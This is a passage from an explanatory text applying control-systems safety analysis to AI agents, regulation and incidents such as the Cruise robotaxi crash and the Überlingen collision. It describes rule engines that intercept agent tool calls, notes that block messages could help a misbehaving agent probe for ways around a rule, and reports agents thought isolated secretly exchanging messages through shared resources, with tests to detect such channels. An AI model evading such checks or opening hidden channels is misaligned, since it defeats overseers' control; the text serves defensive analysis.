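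Infrastructure can enforce a limit only if the limit is precise enough for software to check. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to derive such a limit from a loss. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email.

A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. No attacker is involved and every tool works as intended, yet the user has lost their privacy. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from cases like this and turn each into a specification:

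| Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|
| Emails about a change must leave out private information unless the user authorises it | Event details are private to people not attending, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient |
| The agent must promptly tell everyone attending about a change | An email to each person attending must directly follow every update |

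Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four kinds of rule. A blocklist forbids a flow of data or a sequence of calls, a mustlist requires one, and an allowlist lets one proceed without asking the user. The fourth kind sends anything ambiguous or high-stakes to the user for confirmation. The software therefore interrupts users only when a loss is possible, which should make them less likely to approve requests out of habit.

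Rules need to be checked together as well as one by one, because they can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, blocking all email once the agent has listed the user's events. This rule would make the second specification impossible to meet, because the agent has to list events to find a conflict between them and then email people about the change.

One such check used Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and useful sequences were still possible. The check tested a model of the agent and its tools, and the software to intercept real calls was still future work.

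The rules also depend on labels, because software can't block private data unless the data is marked as private. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. They would add these labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If private data is mislabeled, the software could follow the rule and still release it.

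*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system for coding agents that updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and tries to upload it again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, even though the commands are identical, because copying the inventory made the file confidential.

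To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and records the files it reads and writes. If the actions comply with the rules, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them. This addresses the problem with the late stop order, because Tether checks actions before they take effect. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes as a precaution that data passed between them, which sometimes blocks harmless work.

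In tests on two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one set and 5.0% on the other. Sistla and colleagues define that scope to exclude attacks that break no data-flow rule, as well as actions whose effects the system can't trace in detail, such as database queries. Tether can block those actions entirely, though this reduces usefulness.

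When a rule blocks an agent's request, the agent also needs to know why. *Sapien* (2026), another rule engine, returns a message that identifies the part of the request that failed and the condition it violated. The agent can then correct its process model and try a permitted alternative. The same message could help a misbehaving agent look for a way around the rule, so the rule has to hold even when the agent knows exactly what it forbids. Sistla and colleagues assume such an agent in their design.

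Even a perfectly enforced rule covers only what someone could specify. Tether can stop an agent from uploading the inventory, but none of its rules would detect a subtle flaw in a login page. Catching that flaw depends on tests, which the agent may have written, and on a reviewer, who may have read the agent's explanation first.

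## How do companies and governments fit above the AI?

The person who reviews a coding agent's work has controllers too. A manager sets the reviewer's hours and targets, the company's board sets the manager's budget, and regulators and legislatures limit what the company may do. At these levels the control action may be a law or a budget, and the feedback may take months to arrive.

### From the legislature to the machine

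The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led him upwards, first to the operators, then to the people who planned the operators' work, and finally to managers and lawmakers. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, placed them all in one control structure with six levels. For a bank with a customer-service chatbot, the levels could be:

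| Level | Control action on the level below | Feedback it gets | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Public opinion, accident analyses | Legislators hear from defrauded customers and pass a law |
| Regulators and industry associations | Regulations, standards | Incident reports | The regulator sets a time limit for acting on fraud alerts |
| Company | Policy, budget | Operations reviews, audits | The board pays for night staff |
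| Management | Plans, procedures | Logs, work reports, complaints | The head of customer service decides which cases go to people |
| Staff | Direct actions | Observations, data | An employee switches the chatbot off |
| Hazardous process | | | The chatbot answers customers |

An order changes as it passes down each level. Rasmussen observes that goals at the top are general and that the number of ways to carry them out grows at each level. For example, the law might require banks to act "promptly" on fraud, the regulator might define that as within four hours, and the head of customer service then has to decide whether the four hours include the night.

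Companies also influence the bodies that oversee them. Rasmussen mapped the relations behind several tanker and ferry accidents and found that shipowners influenced the classification societies that inspect ships, and that the industry as a whole influenced legislators. Shipowners had no authority over either, so this influence isn't control in the STPA sense. But a diagram that shows only reports going up would leave out one reason why a rule can be weak.

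Leveson's version, in *Engineering a Safer World*, includes lobbying among the upward arrows. It also splits the structure below the regulators into a branch for developing a system and a branch for operating it. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
                      Legislature
               laws   |   ^   hearings, lobbying,
                      v   |   accident reports
          Regulators, courts, insurers, unions
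 standards,  |   ^  design and       rules,      |   ^  incident
 approval    v   |  test evidence    penalties   v   |  reports
      Developing company                  Operating company
 policy,     |   ^  hazard           budget,     |   ^  audits,
 budget      v   |  analyses         procedures  v   |  complaints
    Designers and testers                 Staff and machine
               ---  instructions, updates  --->
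               <---  faults, change requests  ---
```

The sideways arrows at the bottom matter because the people who see a design fail often can't fix it. A hospital may notice that a model does badly on very small infants, but only the developer can retrain it. If the hospital never reports the problem, the developer's process model stays as it was at release.

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) adds a test stage between the two branches, because a design is first operated during testing. The trial OpenAI ran with a small group of users before releasing the sycophantic ChatGPT update would belong in this stage.

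### Why the upper loops are slow and see less

Rasmussen found that technology changes faster than the way companies manage it, and that law changes more slowly still. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in one evening, whereas Rasmussen reports that regulators typically need six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. The EU AI Act is within that range, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and its duties for high-risk AI systems are now due to start in December 2027.

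A controller can't correct a disturbance that ends before feedback about it arrives. Legislatures and regulators therefore do most of their useful work in advance, by deciding who may stop a system, what evidence a company must have before release and who the company must tell when something goes wrong.

Companies and governments also have less detail to work with, because each level summarises before it reports to the level above. Rasmussen writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different parts of the shipping business had decided on extra equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking procedures. Each decision saved time or money for the part that made it, but the people making these decisions could not easily see how they combined.

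Safeguards can make this worse. If a plant has several independent defences and someone disables one, nothing visible happens, so there is no incident to report. A regulator who reads "no incidents this year" can't tell whether all the defences are intact or only one is.

Organizations at the upper levels receive information from more sources. An AI company that sees a strange failure once may dismiss it, but a regulator that receives the same report from five companies has reason to look for a common cause.

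### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash. Cruise (2024) released the legal report in a filing with a state regulator and attached a redacted copy of the technical report. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the reports' timelines and draws safety lessons, which neither firm had been asked to do.

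The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and fled. The Cruise car had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for that possibility. The car then lost track of her. When the impact threw her into its lane, 0.78 seconds remained before the car would hit her. Exponent calculated that immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car braked hard only after it had hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

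The collision software recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, which can make sense. It stood still for a twentieth of a second and then pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the system treated as a fault in the car's own motion. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

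Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In STPA's terms, pulling over was an unsafe control action caused by a wrong process model.

The car also had a human controller above it. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred a quick pullover because earlier robotaxis had drawn heavy public criticism for stopping in the road and blocking traffic. If so, public pressure to keep robotaxis from blocking traffic contributed to a worse problem.

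### How the news travelled up

The remote staff had evidence of the dragging almost immediately. According to notes from a later internal interview, one operator saw the woman thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. But the remote team classed the event as a "minor collision", and 20 minutes after the crash Cruise's incident team gave it the severity rating for that class.

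A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that began two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He was instructed to bring in his phone instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, and the pictures reached the company's database by 2:23 a.m. A complete video was ready at 2:14, but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. At 3:45 an engineer worked out what had happened from the remote centre's data and posted it to his colleagues. The information took more than six hours to get from the contractors to the company's own staff.

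Senior managers spent much of that night on press reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact, which they didn't know was false.

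More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators on 3 October. From then on, the weak point was communication between the company and the regulators above it.

| Who | Authority over Cruise | What it learned of the dragging, and when |
|---|---|---|
| City police, fire and transport agencies | None over its permits | Saw the full video and discussed the dragging on 3 October |
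| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash reporting and recalls | Received the video on 3 October, but no written account until 2 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits for driverless cars | Says it first heard from another agency; Cruise shared the full video by 16 October |
| Journalists | None | Saw a video that ended before the dragging |

*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) explains that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission share jurisdiction over driverless cars. The city, which was the best-informed party but had the least power, had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing the fleet to expand. The commission approved the expansion anyway. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company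 to cut back.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff meant to let the video "speak for itself". They played it, or tried to, and waited for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise had to send NHTSA a written report within a day. It did so on time but omitted the dragging, and omitted it again in a second report ten days after the crash. Koopman notes that a senior lawyer and the communications director had both approved a draft without it.

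The dispute over whether Cruise deliberately hid the dragging lasted a year. Cruise at first rejected the DMV's account, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators, and found that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That admission carries more weight than Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise paid for. Under the terms described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise must pay a $500,000 fine and prosecutors can revive the charge under a three-year agreement.

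Cruise kept its fleet on the road for 22 days after the crash. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits immediately and, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), with no set end date. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. Liedtke (2023), in *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise*, reports that the commission that had approved the expansion threatened a fine.

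The DMV's control action was about as strong and fast as a regulator's can be, since it could stop the fleet in a day. But it needed a reason to act, and it usually relied on Cruise for the information that would provide one. NHTSA found the omission because it could demand the video and compare it with the written report. NHTSA's later settlement with Cruise included a $1.5 million penalty but mostly added feedback. Cruise had to report its mileage, fleet size, software updates and traffic violations, and meet with the agency every quarter.

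### Current AI laws as control loops

Lawmakers have started to build control loops of this kind for AI developers. Several of the newest laws cover only the companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law or accord | Controller | Control action | Feedback | Enforcement |
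|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Developers must manage risks and allow for human oversight; users must appoint competent overseers | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Withdrawal from the market; fines up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Critical incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
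| Illinois SB 315 | State of Illinois | Similar to California's | Incident reports; independent audits from 2028 | Binding from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT, an office of the Department of Financial Services | Register, publish a framework and model reports | Critical incidents within 72 hours; quarterly risk summaries | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | The companies' own boards | Internal controls | An outside auditor | None in law |

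The EU AI Act comes closest to Leveson's two branches, with duties for "providers", who develop an AI system, and "deployers", who use it. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authorities. The report to the provider is one of the sideways arrows in Leveson's diagram. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can override or stop it, and the deployer must give that job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These requirements cover much of what separates a real overseer from a nominal one, although the Act sets no minimum time for examining a case.

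Most of that loop is not yet running. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start that August. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The American state laws deal with the development branch. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a business doesn't take on the developer's duties just by buying an ordinary AI application. A bank that uses a well-tested model recklessly is therefore outside these control loops, though banking and consumer law still apply to it.

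New York has moved fastest since the autumn. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that a company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that make this reasonable to believe. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must also alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too, so the state has at least one source of information that the developer doesn't control.

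Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives that person no legal means to act on a bad audit. It may still help a board that wants to control its own company.

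### Where the loops are incomplete

Feedback is the weakest part of the state laws because most of it comes from the developer. The developer writes the framework, decides whether an event counts as an incident and drafts the report. Cruise met its one-day deadline, but its report left out the worst of the accident. Neither a 72-hour nor a 15-day reporting deadline helps much unless the regulator can check the report against logs or other raw data.

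It is also uncertain when the clock starts. Cruise's contractors saw the dragging immediately, its staff understood it six hours later, and Quinn Emanuel found no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the remote operators involved until weeks afterwards. An AI company may likewise depend on contractors to review outputs, and it would matter a great deal whether their knowledge counts as the company's.

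Some warnings may never be reported. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that provision, a company whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, but a definition based on injury excludes many near misses involving AI.

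New York also exempts the reports from its public records law. In terms of Rasmussen's levels, this is a drawback because legislators respond partly to public opinion, and the public can't respond to incidents it never hears about.

Regulators also have limited means of enforcement. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at New York's $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. The state laws rely mainly on such fines and give regulators no power comparable to the DMV's authority to take a fleet off the road. European authorities can order a high-risk system off the market, but only once the duties apply.

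### Lighter or tighter rules

Rasmussen gives supporters of lighter rules their best argument. If a detailed rule takes six to ten years to write, it will describe outdated technology. He notes that American regulators gained more from a "general duty clause", which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure people. Employers choose the method, so the people who know the process write the details. The Cruise crash fits this view. One Cruise employee called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical", so a regulator is unlikely to have written a rule for it in advance.

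Supporters of lighter rules also object to duplication. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the overlapping rules that large developers face from January, with one reporting deadline in New York, another in California and an audit requirement in Illinois. During an incident, the people who write the reports may be the same people who are trying to contain it, and early reports are less accurate. Keeping reports confidential also has a purpose, because companies may be more candid in private and a public account of a security flaw could help an attacker.

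The argument for tighter rules starts from the same work by Rasmussen, who expects companies under competitive pressure to drift towards the edge of what is safe through many small savings that each look reasonable. A framework that the company writes and can revise can drift in the same way. Rasmussen reports that critics found general duties too loose to enforce, and that governments responded by requiring companies to document how they complied and disclose this to officials and the people at risk.

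These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly concerns how much detail to put in the control action and the other feedback and enforcement. A law can let the developer choose the safeguards and still give the regulator access to logs, an independent auditor and the power to suspend a system. The Cruise case suggests that access, auditing and the power to suspend would be more useful than longer rules or shorter deadlines.

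One road traffic case may make the problem look too easy. A bystander called the emergency services, firefighters freed the woman, and another agency told the DMV about the dragging. When a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, there may be no bystander or fire crew, and the regulator would then have to rely on auditors and whistleblowers. In Illinois, the audits do not begin until 2028.

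## What happens when control loops sit side by side?

Adjacent loops are control loops that affect each other although neither has authority over the other. For example, the city agencies and the regulators that dealt with Cruise had no authority over one another, but what one learned about the crash could change what another did.

Two thermostats in one room can work against each other. In this example, one turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, while the other turns an air conditioner on above 20 and off below 18. When the heater warms the room past 20, the air conditioner starts. If the heater is stronger, the room keeps warming to 21, where the heater turns off. The room then cools to 19, the heater comes back on, and the temperature rises again. The temperature never drops below 18, so the air conditioner never stops.

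The room stays between 19 and 21 degrees, so the heater's thermostat detects no problem except that the room seems to lose heat quickly. The waste shows up only in the electricity bill. Setting the air conditioner to start at 24 degrees and stop at 22 would stop the two from working against each other, because their ranges would no longer overlap.

### How one loop can reach another

Loops can also affect each other without acting on the same thing:

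| Connection | Example | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers act on one process | The heater and the air conditioner | Two downward arrows into one box |
| One loop's output is another's input | A hospital's AI ranks patients using summaries that another company's AI writes | A sideways arrow from one loop to the other |
| The loops share an environment | Two navigation apps send drivers down the same side road | The road as a separate box that both groups of drivers use |

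In the hospital, the company that writes the summaries might shorten them because physicians prefer them short. Its ratings go up, but the ranking AI no longer gets details it needs and ranks a sick patient too low. Nobody has changed the ranking AI, so its team has no obvious reason to test it again.

The navigation apps don't even exchange data. Suppose an accident blocks a motorway and the side road has room for 600 more cars an hour. Each app sends 500 cars an hour that way. Either app's choice would have been good on its own, but together they send 1,000 and the road jams. Both apps then detect the jam and send drivers back to the motorway. A developer would miss this if they tested one app in a simulation where the other traffic never reacted.

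Barrett and colleagues mention the first two connections in the table, as secondary controllers and as inputs and outputs that pass between systems.

### When another controller hides the problem

A second controller can make it harder to tell whether the first works. Suppose a bank's AI screens payments for fraud, and a card network's AI then screens whatever the bank lets through. Each catches 90% of the fraud that reaches it. Out of 1,000 fraudulent payments, the bank's AI misses 100, the network's AI catches 90 of those, and 10 succeed.

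An update now makes the bank's AI worse, so it catches only 50% of frauds. It misses 500 payments, the network catches 450 of them, and 50 succeed. If the bank judges its AI by fraud losses, it sees only 40 more successful frauds, although its AI missed 400 more, because the card network caught the other 360. In practice, a fraud that one AI misses may be more likely to get past the other, in which case more would succeed.

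Low losses can also lead each company to assume that the other will deal with a doubtful payment, and to cut its own review staff because the other has reviewers. Each company's process model then contains a safeguard that the other has removed. To judge its own AI, the bank needs the network to report every fraud it catches after the bank has approved the payment. The bank also needs notice when the network cuts its checks.

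### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided near the town of Überlingen with a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. All 71 people on both aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar.

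An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Each also carried TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and advises the crew to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The units on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. These were the orders in the last minute:

```
 Boeing's TCAS      one climbs,     Tupolev's TCAS      Air traffic
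      unit        <------------->        unit           controller
       |           one descends           |                 |
       | descend                          | climb           | descend
       v                                  v                 v
 [ Boeing crew ]                    [       Tupolev crew       ]
```

The Boeing's timings come from BFU, and the Tupolev's from David Learmount of FlightGlobal, who reported on the same investigation:

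| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich that it is making a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

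The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS advised a climb. They kept descending, and Learmount thinks the controller's second call may have confirmed their decision. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending.

Either set of orders would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 1,110 feet below the Boeing's cruising level. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet underneath. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, they would have moved apart.

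Neither TCAS nor the air traffic controller had the other's order in its process model. TCAS had no access to what the controller said on the radio, and the controller depended on the crews to tell him what TCAS had advised. The Boeing crew made their report 16 seconds after he had repeated his order. Even if he had then understood the situation perfectly, he would have had only 13 seconds to correct it.

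BFU also found causes at higher levels. The controller noticed the conflict and gave his order too late to ensure the required separation. He was working alone because the company's management had for years allowed one of the two night controllers to rest when traffic was light. The international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had two sources of orders and no consistent rule for choosing between them.

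The bodies that write aviation rules had authority over both loops and could decide which order takes priority. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilot website Code7700, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should follow TCAS rather than the controller. This seems right because TCAS coordinates with the other aircraft, and an order from the ground may already be out of date.

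Conflicting orders can do damage by delaying a response, even if nobody follows the wrong order. Wataru Suzuki's MIT thesis (2025) on semi-automatic operation of Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen describes a driver who responds late because spoken instructions conflict with the signals. A nurse could lose time in the same way if dosing software and a physician specified different doses, unless the hospital had decided beforehand which to follow.

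### The $23 million book about flies

Two controllers can also cause trouble without giving conflicting orders. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how two booksellers' pricing programs had pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, into the millions. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

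Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price slightly below that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to about 27% above profnath's:

```
profnath's new price   = 0.9983   × bordeebook's last price
bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × profnath's new price
                       = 1.2684   × bordeebook's last price
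```

Each full round therefore raised both prices by about 26.8%. Starting from the first price Eisen saw and applying his two factors gives:

| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| After one round | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| After two rounds | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

By the end of the next day, Eisen saw a price of $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated figure. Eight more rounds lead to the book's peak price of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April.

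Both rules make some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer anyway. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed a margin.

Each pricing rule is stable on its own. If the other seller's price stays at $100, profnath settles at $99.83 and bordeebook at $127.06, so a developer who tested either program against fixed prices would find nothing wrong. The instability appears only when each program responds to the other, because a change in either price then comes back multiplied by 1.2684. Engineers call this multiplier the loop gain, and with simple rules like these, prices grow without limit whenever it is above 1.

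If the product of the two sellers' price multipliers is below 1, prices fall. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17% would halve their prices in about 204 rounds, which could be as unwelcome to them as runaway price increases.

The growth is easy to miss at the start. At one round a day, a book priced at $106.23 would look only a little expensive for the first few days, but it would pass $1 million after 39 days. A price limit in either program would have stopped the growth. If profnath had refused to go above $500, bordeebook would have settled at about $635. Either seller could have set a limit without knowing the other's rule, or even that the other used a program.

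A person seems to have stepped in eventually. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97, so bordeebook was still applying the same rule to profnath's new price.

Amazon could also have imposed a limit, since it ran the marketplace. Adjacent loops often share a higher-level controller that can set priorities or limits, though some markets have none.

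### STPA for controllers that work together

Ordinary STPA already prompts analysts to consider neighbouring loops. The diagram of possible causes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* includes conflicting control actions, missing or wrong communication with another controller, and missing or wrong process inputs. These prompts are brief, but two theses supervised by Leveson at MIT turn them into procedures.

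In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), Kip Johnson added steps to STPA to find how poor coordination can lead to unsafe control actions. His guidance has four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check. He applied this method, STPA-Coordination, to flying drones among other military and civil aircraft, and found hazardous scenarios that were not in the official analysis. He also extended CAST, a method for investigating accidents with STAMP, and used it on a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq.

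Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is not the same as communication. The Boeing's crew communicated with Zurich, but too late for anyone to coordinate. Pennington and colleagues put an analysis of a "loyal wingman", a drone that flies alongside a crewed aircraft, into engineering software, which took 54 hours of modelling. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, apply the same method to drone swarms at Norway's defence research establishment.

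The other extension, in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023), replaces the single unsafe control action with an unsafe combination of control actions by several controllers. Suppose two AI agents from different teams maintain one database. The first deletes old records when the disk is nearly full, and the second copies old records to an archive.

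| Deleting agent | Archiving agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | The disk fills up and the database stops |
| Does nothing | Copies the records | The records are safe, but the disk still fills up |
| Deletes the records | Does nothing | The records are gone |
| Deletes the records | Copies the records | Safe only if the copying ends before the deletion starts |

An analyst using ordinary STPA could identify the risk of losing records by asking when deletion is unsafe. The table makes it harder to overlook the problem in the first row, where each agent may be waiting for the other, or the timing problem in the last row. Kopeikin and colleagues examine timing separately by asking which action starts or ends first.

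Two controllers with two actions each have 16 possible combinations, because each action is either taken or not. For two crews who can each climb or descend, nine remain after removing those in which an aircraft does both at once. If the aircraft start at the same height and move equally fast, they stay at the same height as each other in three of the nine: both climb, both descend, or both stay level.

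The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents with three possible actions each have more than a billion, too many for any team to discuss. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin uses an algorithm that groups similar combinations and automates part of the search for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed aircraft working with drones, his method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Kopeikin and Johnson each tested their own method, so their results show that these methods can add something to an analysis, but not how much other analysts would gain from using them.

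Kopeikin and colleagues also classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature by nine features of collaborative control, including shared authority, handing authority from one controller to another, and keeping process models aligned. In their sample, which they do not claim is representative, planned systems had more of these features than systems already in use. Two of the nine are especially relevant to AI agents: controllers may join or leave during operation, and the connections between them may change. Either change may make a diagram of the agents inaccurate while the system is still running.

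### Links missing from the diagram

Analysts usually draw a control structure from design documents, which show the intended connections. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents thought to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages. Two agents may therefore be communicating even if the control structure shows no arrow between them.

Two agents with separate tasks may both be able to write to the same folder, log or web page. If one leaves a note there and the other reads it, they have a channel that neither agent's team controls. This differs from one agent delegating work to another, where somebody has at least assigned a task and can expect a report.

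Checking each pair of agents for links soon becomes impractical, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950. It is easier to list every resource that more than one agent can use and draw each as its own box, with an arrow from every agent that can write to it and an arrow to every agent that can read it. The diagram then shows possible channels, whether or not agents have used them. If agents do not need to share a folder, giving them separate folders removes that channel.

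The team can also test for links it has not thought of. It can put a unique, harmless phrase in a file that only one agent should see, then search the other agents' outputs for it. It can also pause one agent and check whether the others change what they do. The phrase test finds copied text but would miss two agents that influence each other by slowing down a shared server. Pausing one of them might reveal that link. The booksellers could have run the same kind of test by holding one price fixed for a few days and checking whether the other stopped rising.

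## Which control relations apply at each stage of an AI system's life?

Barrett and colleagues note that different control arrangements apply to the same AI at different stages of its life. For example, a diagram of the sepsis alarm in use on a hospital ward leaves out the people who chose its training data. They finished their work before the alarm scored its first infant, but their mistakes can still cause false alarms years later. Rismani and colleagues drew separate diagrams for data, development and use. The table below applies the same idea to eight stages, including retirement, which neither study analyses.

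| Stage | Controller | Controlled process | Main control actions | Feedback | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data team | Dataset | Choose sources, filter, label | Samples, statistics, faults that later teams report | An older model may filter or label |
| Design | Product and research teams | Plans for the model and product | Set the purpose, reward and limits | Reviews, small trial runs | An older model may write code |
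| Training | Training team | Model | Change the data or reward, stop the run | Reward curves, sampled outputs, alerts | Controlled process, which may also use tools |
| Evaluation | Whoever approves release | Candidate model | Approve, reject, send back to training | Test results, attempts to break the safeguards | Controlled process; another model may grade it |
| Release and integration | Product team | Product around the model | Set filters and permissions, choose the first users | Trial users, records of blocked requests | One part of a product |
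| Operation | Operator | Model, or the activity around it | Restrict, correct, stop | Complaints, logs, incidents | Controlled process, adviser, controller or controlling agent |
| Update | Developer and operator | Version in use | Replace, delay, restore the old version | Comparison of the two versions | Controlled process |
| Retirement | Owner | Remaining copies and everything that depends on them | Revoke access, move the work elsewhere | Requests that still arrive | Controlled process |

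The stages repeat and overlap. A model that shows a fault in evaluation goes back to training, and in a small project one person may do several of these jobs. In the sepsis project, the same people collected and processed the data, so they were almost certain to hear about each other's mistakes. Larger organisations have to arrange that feedback deliberately.

### One image generator, three diagrams

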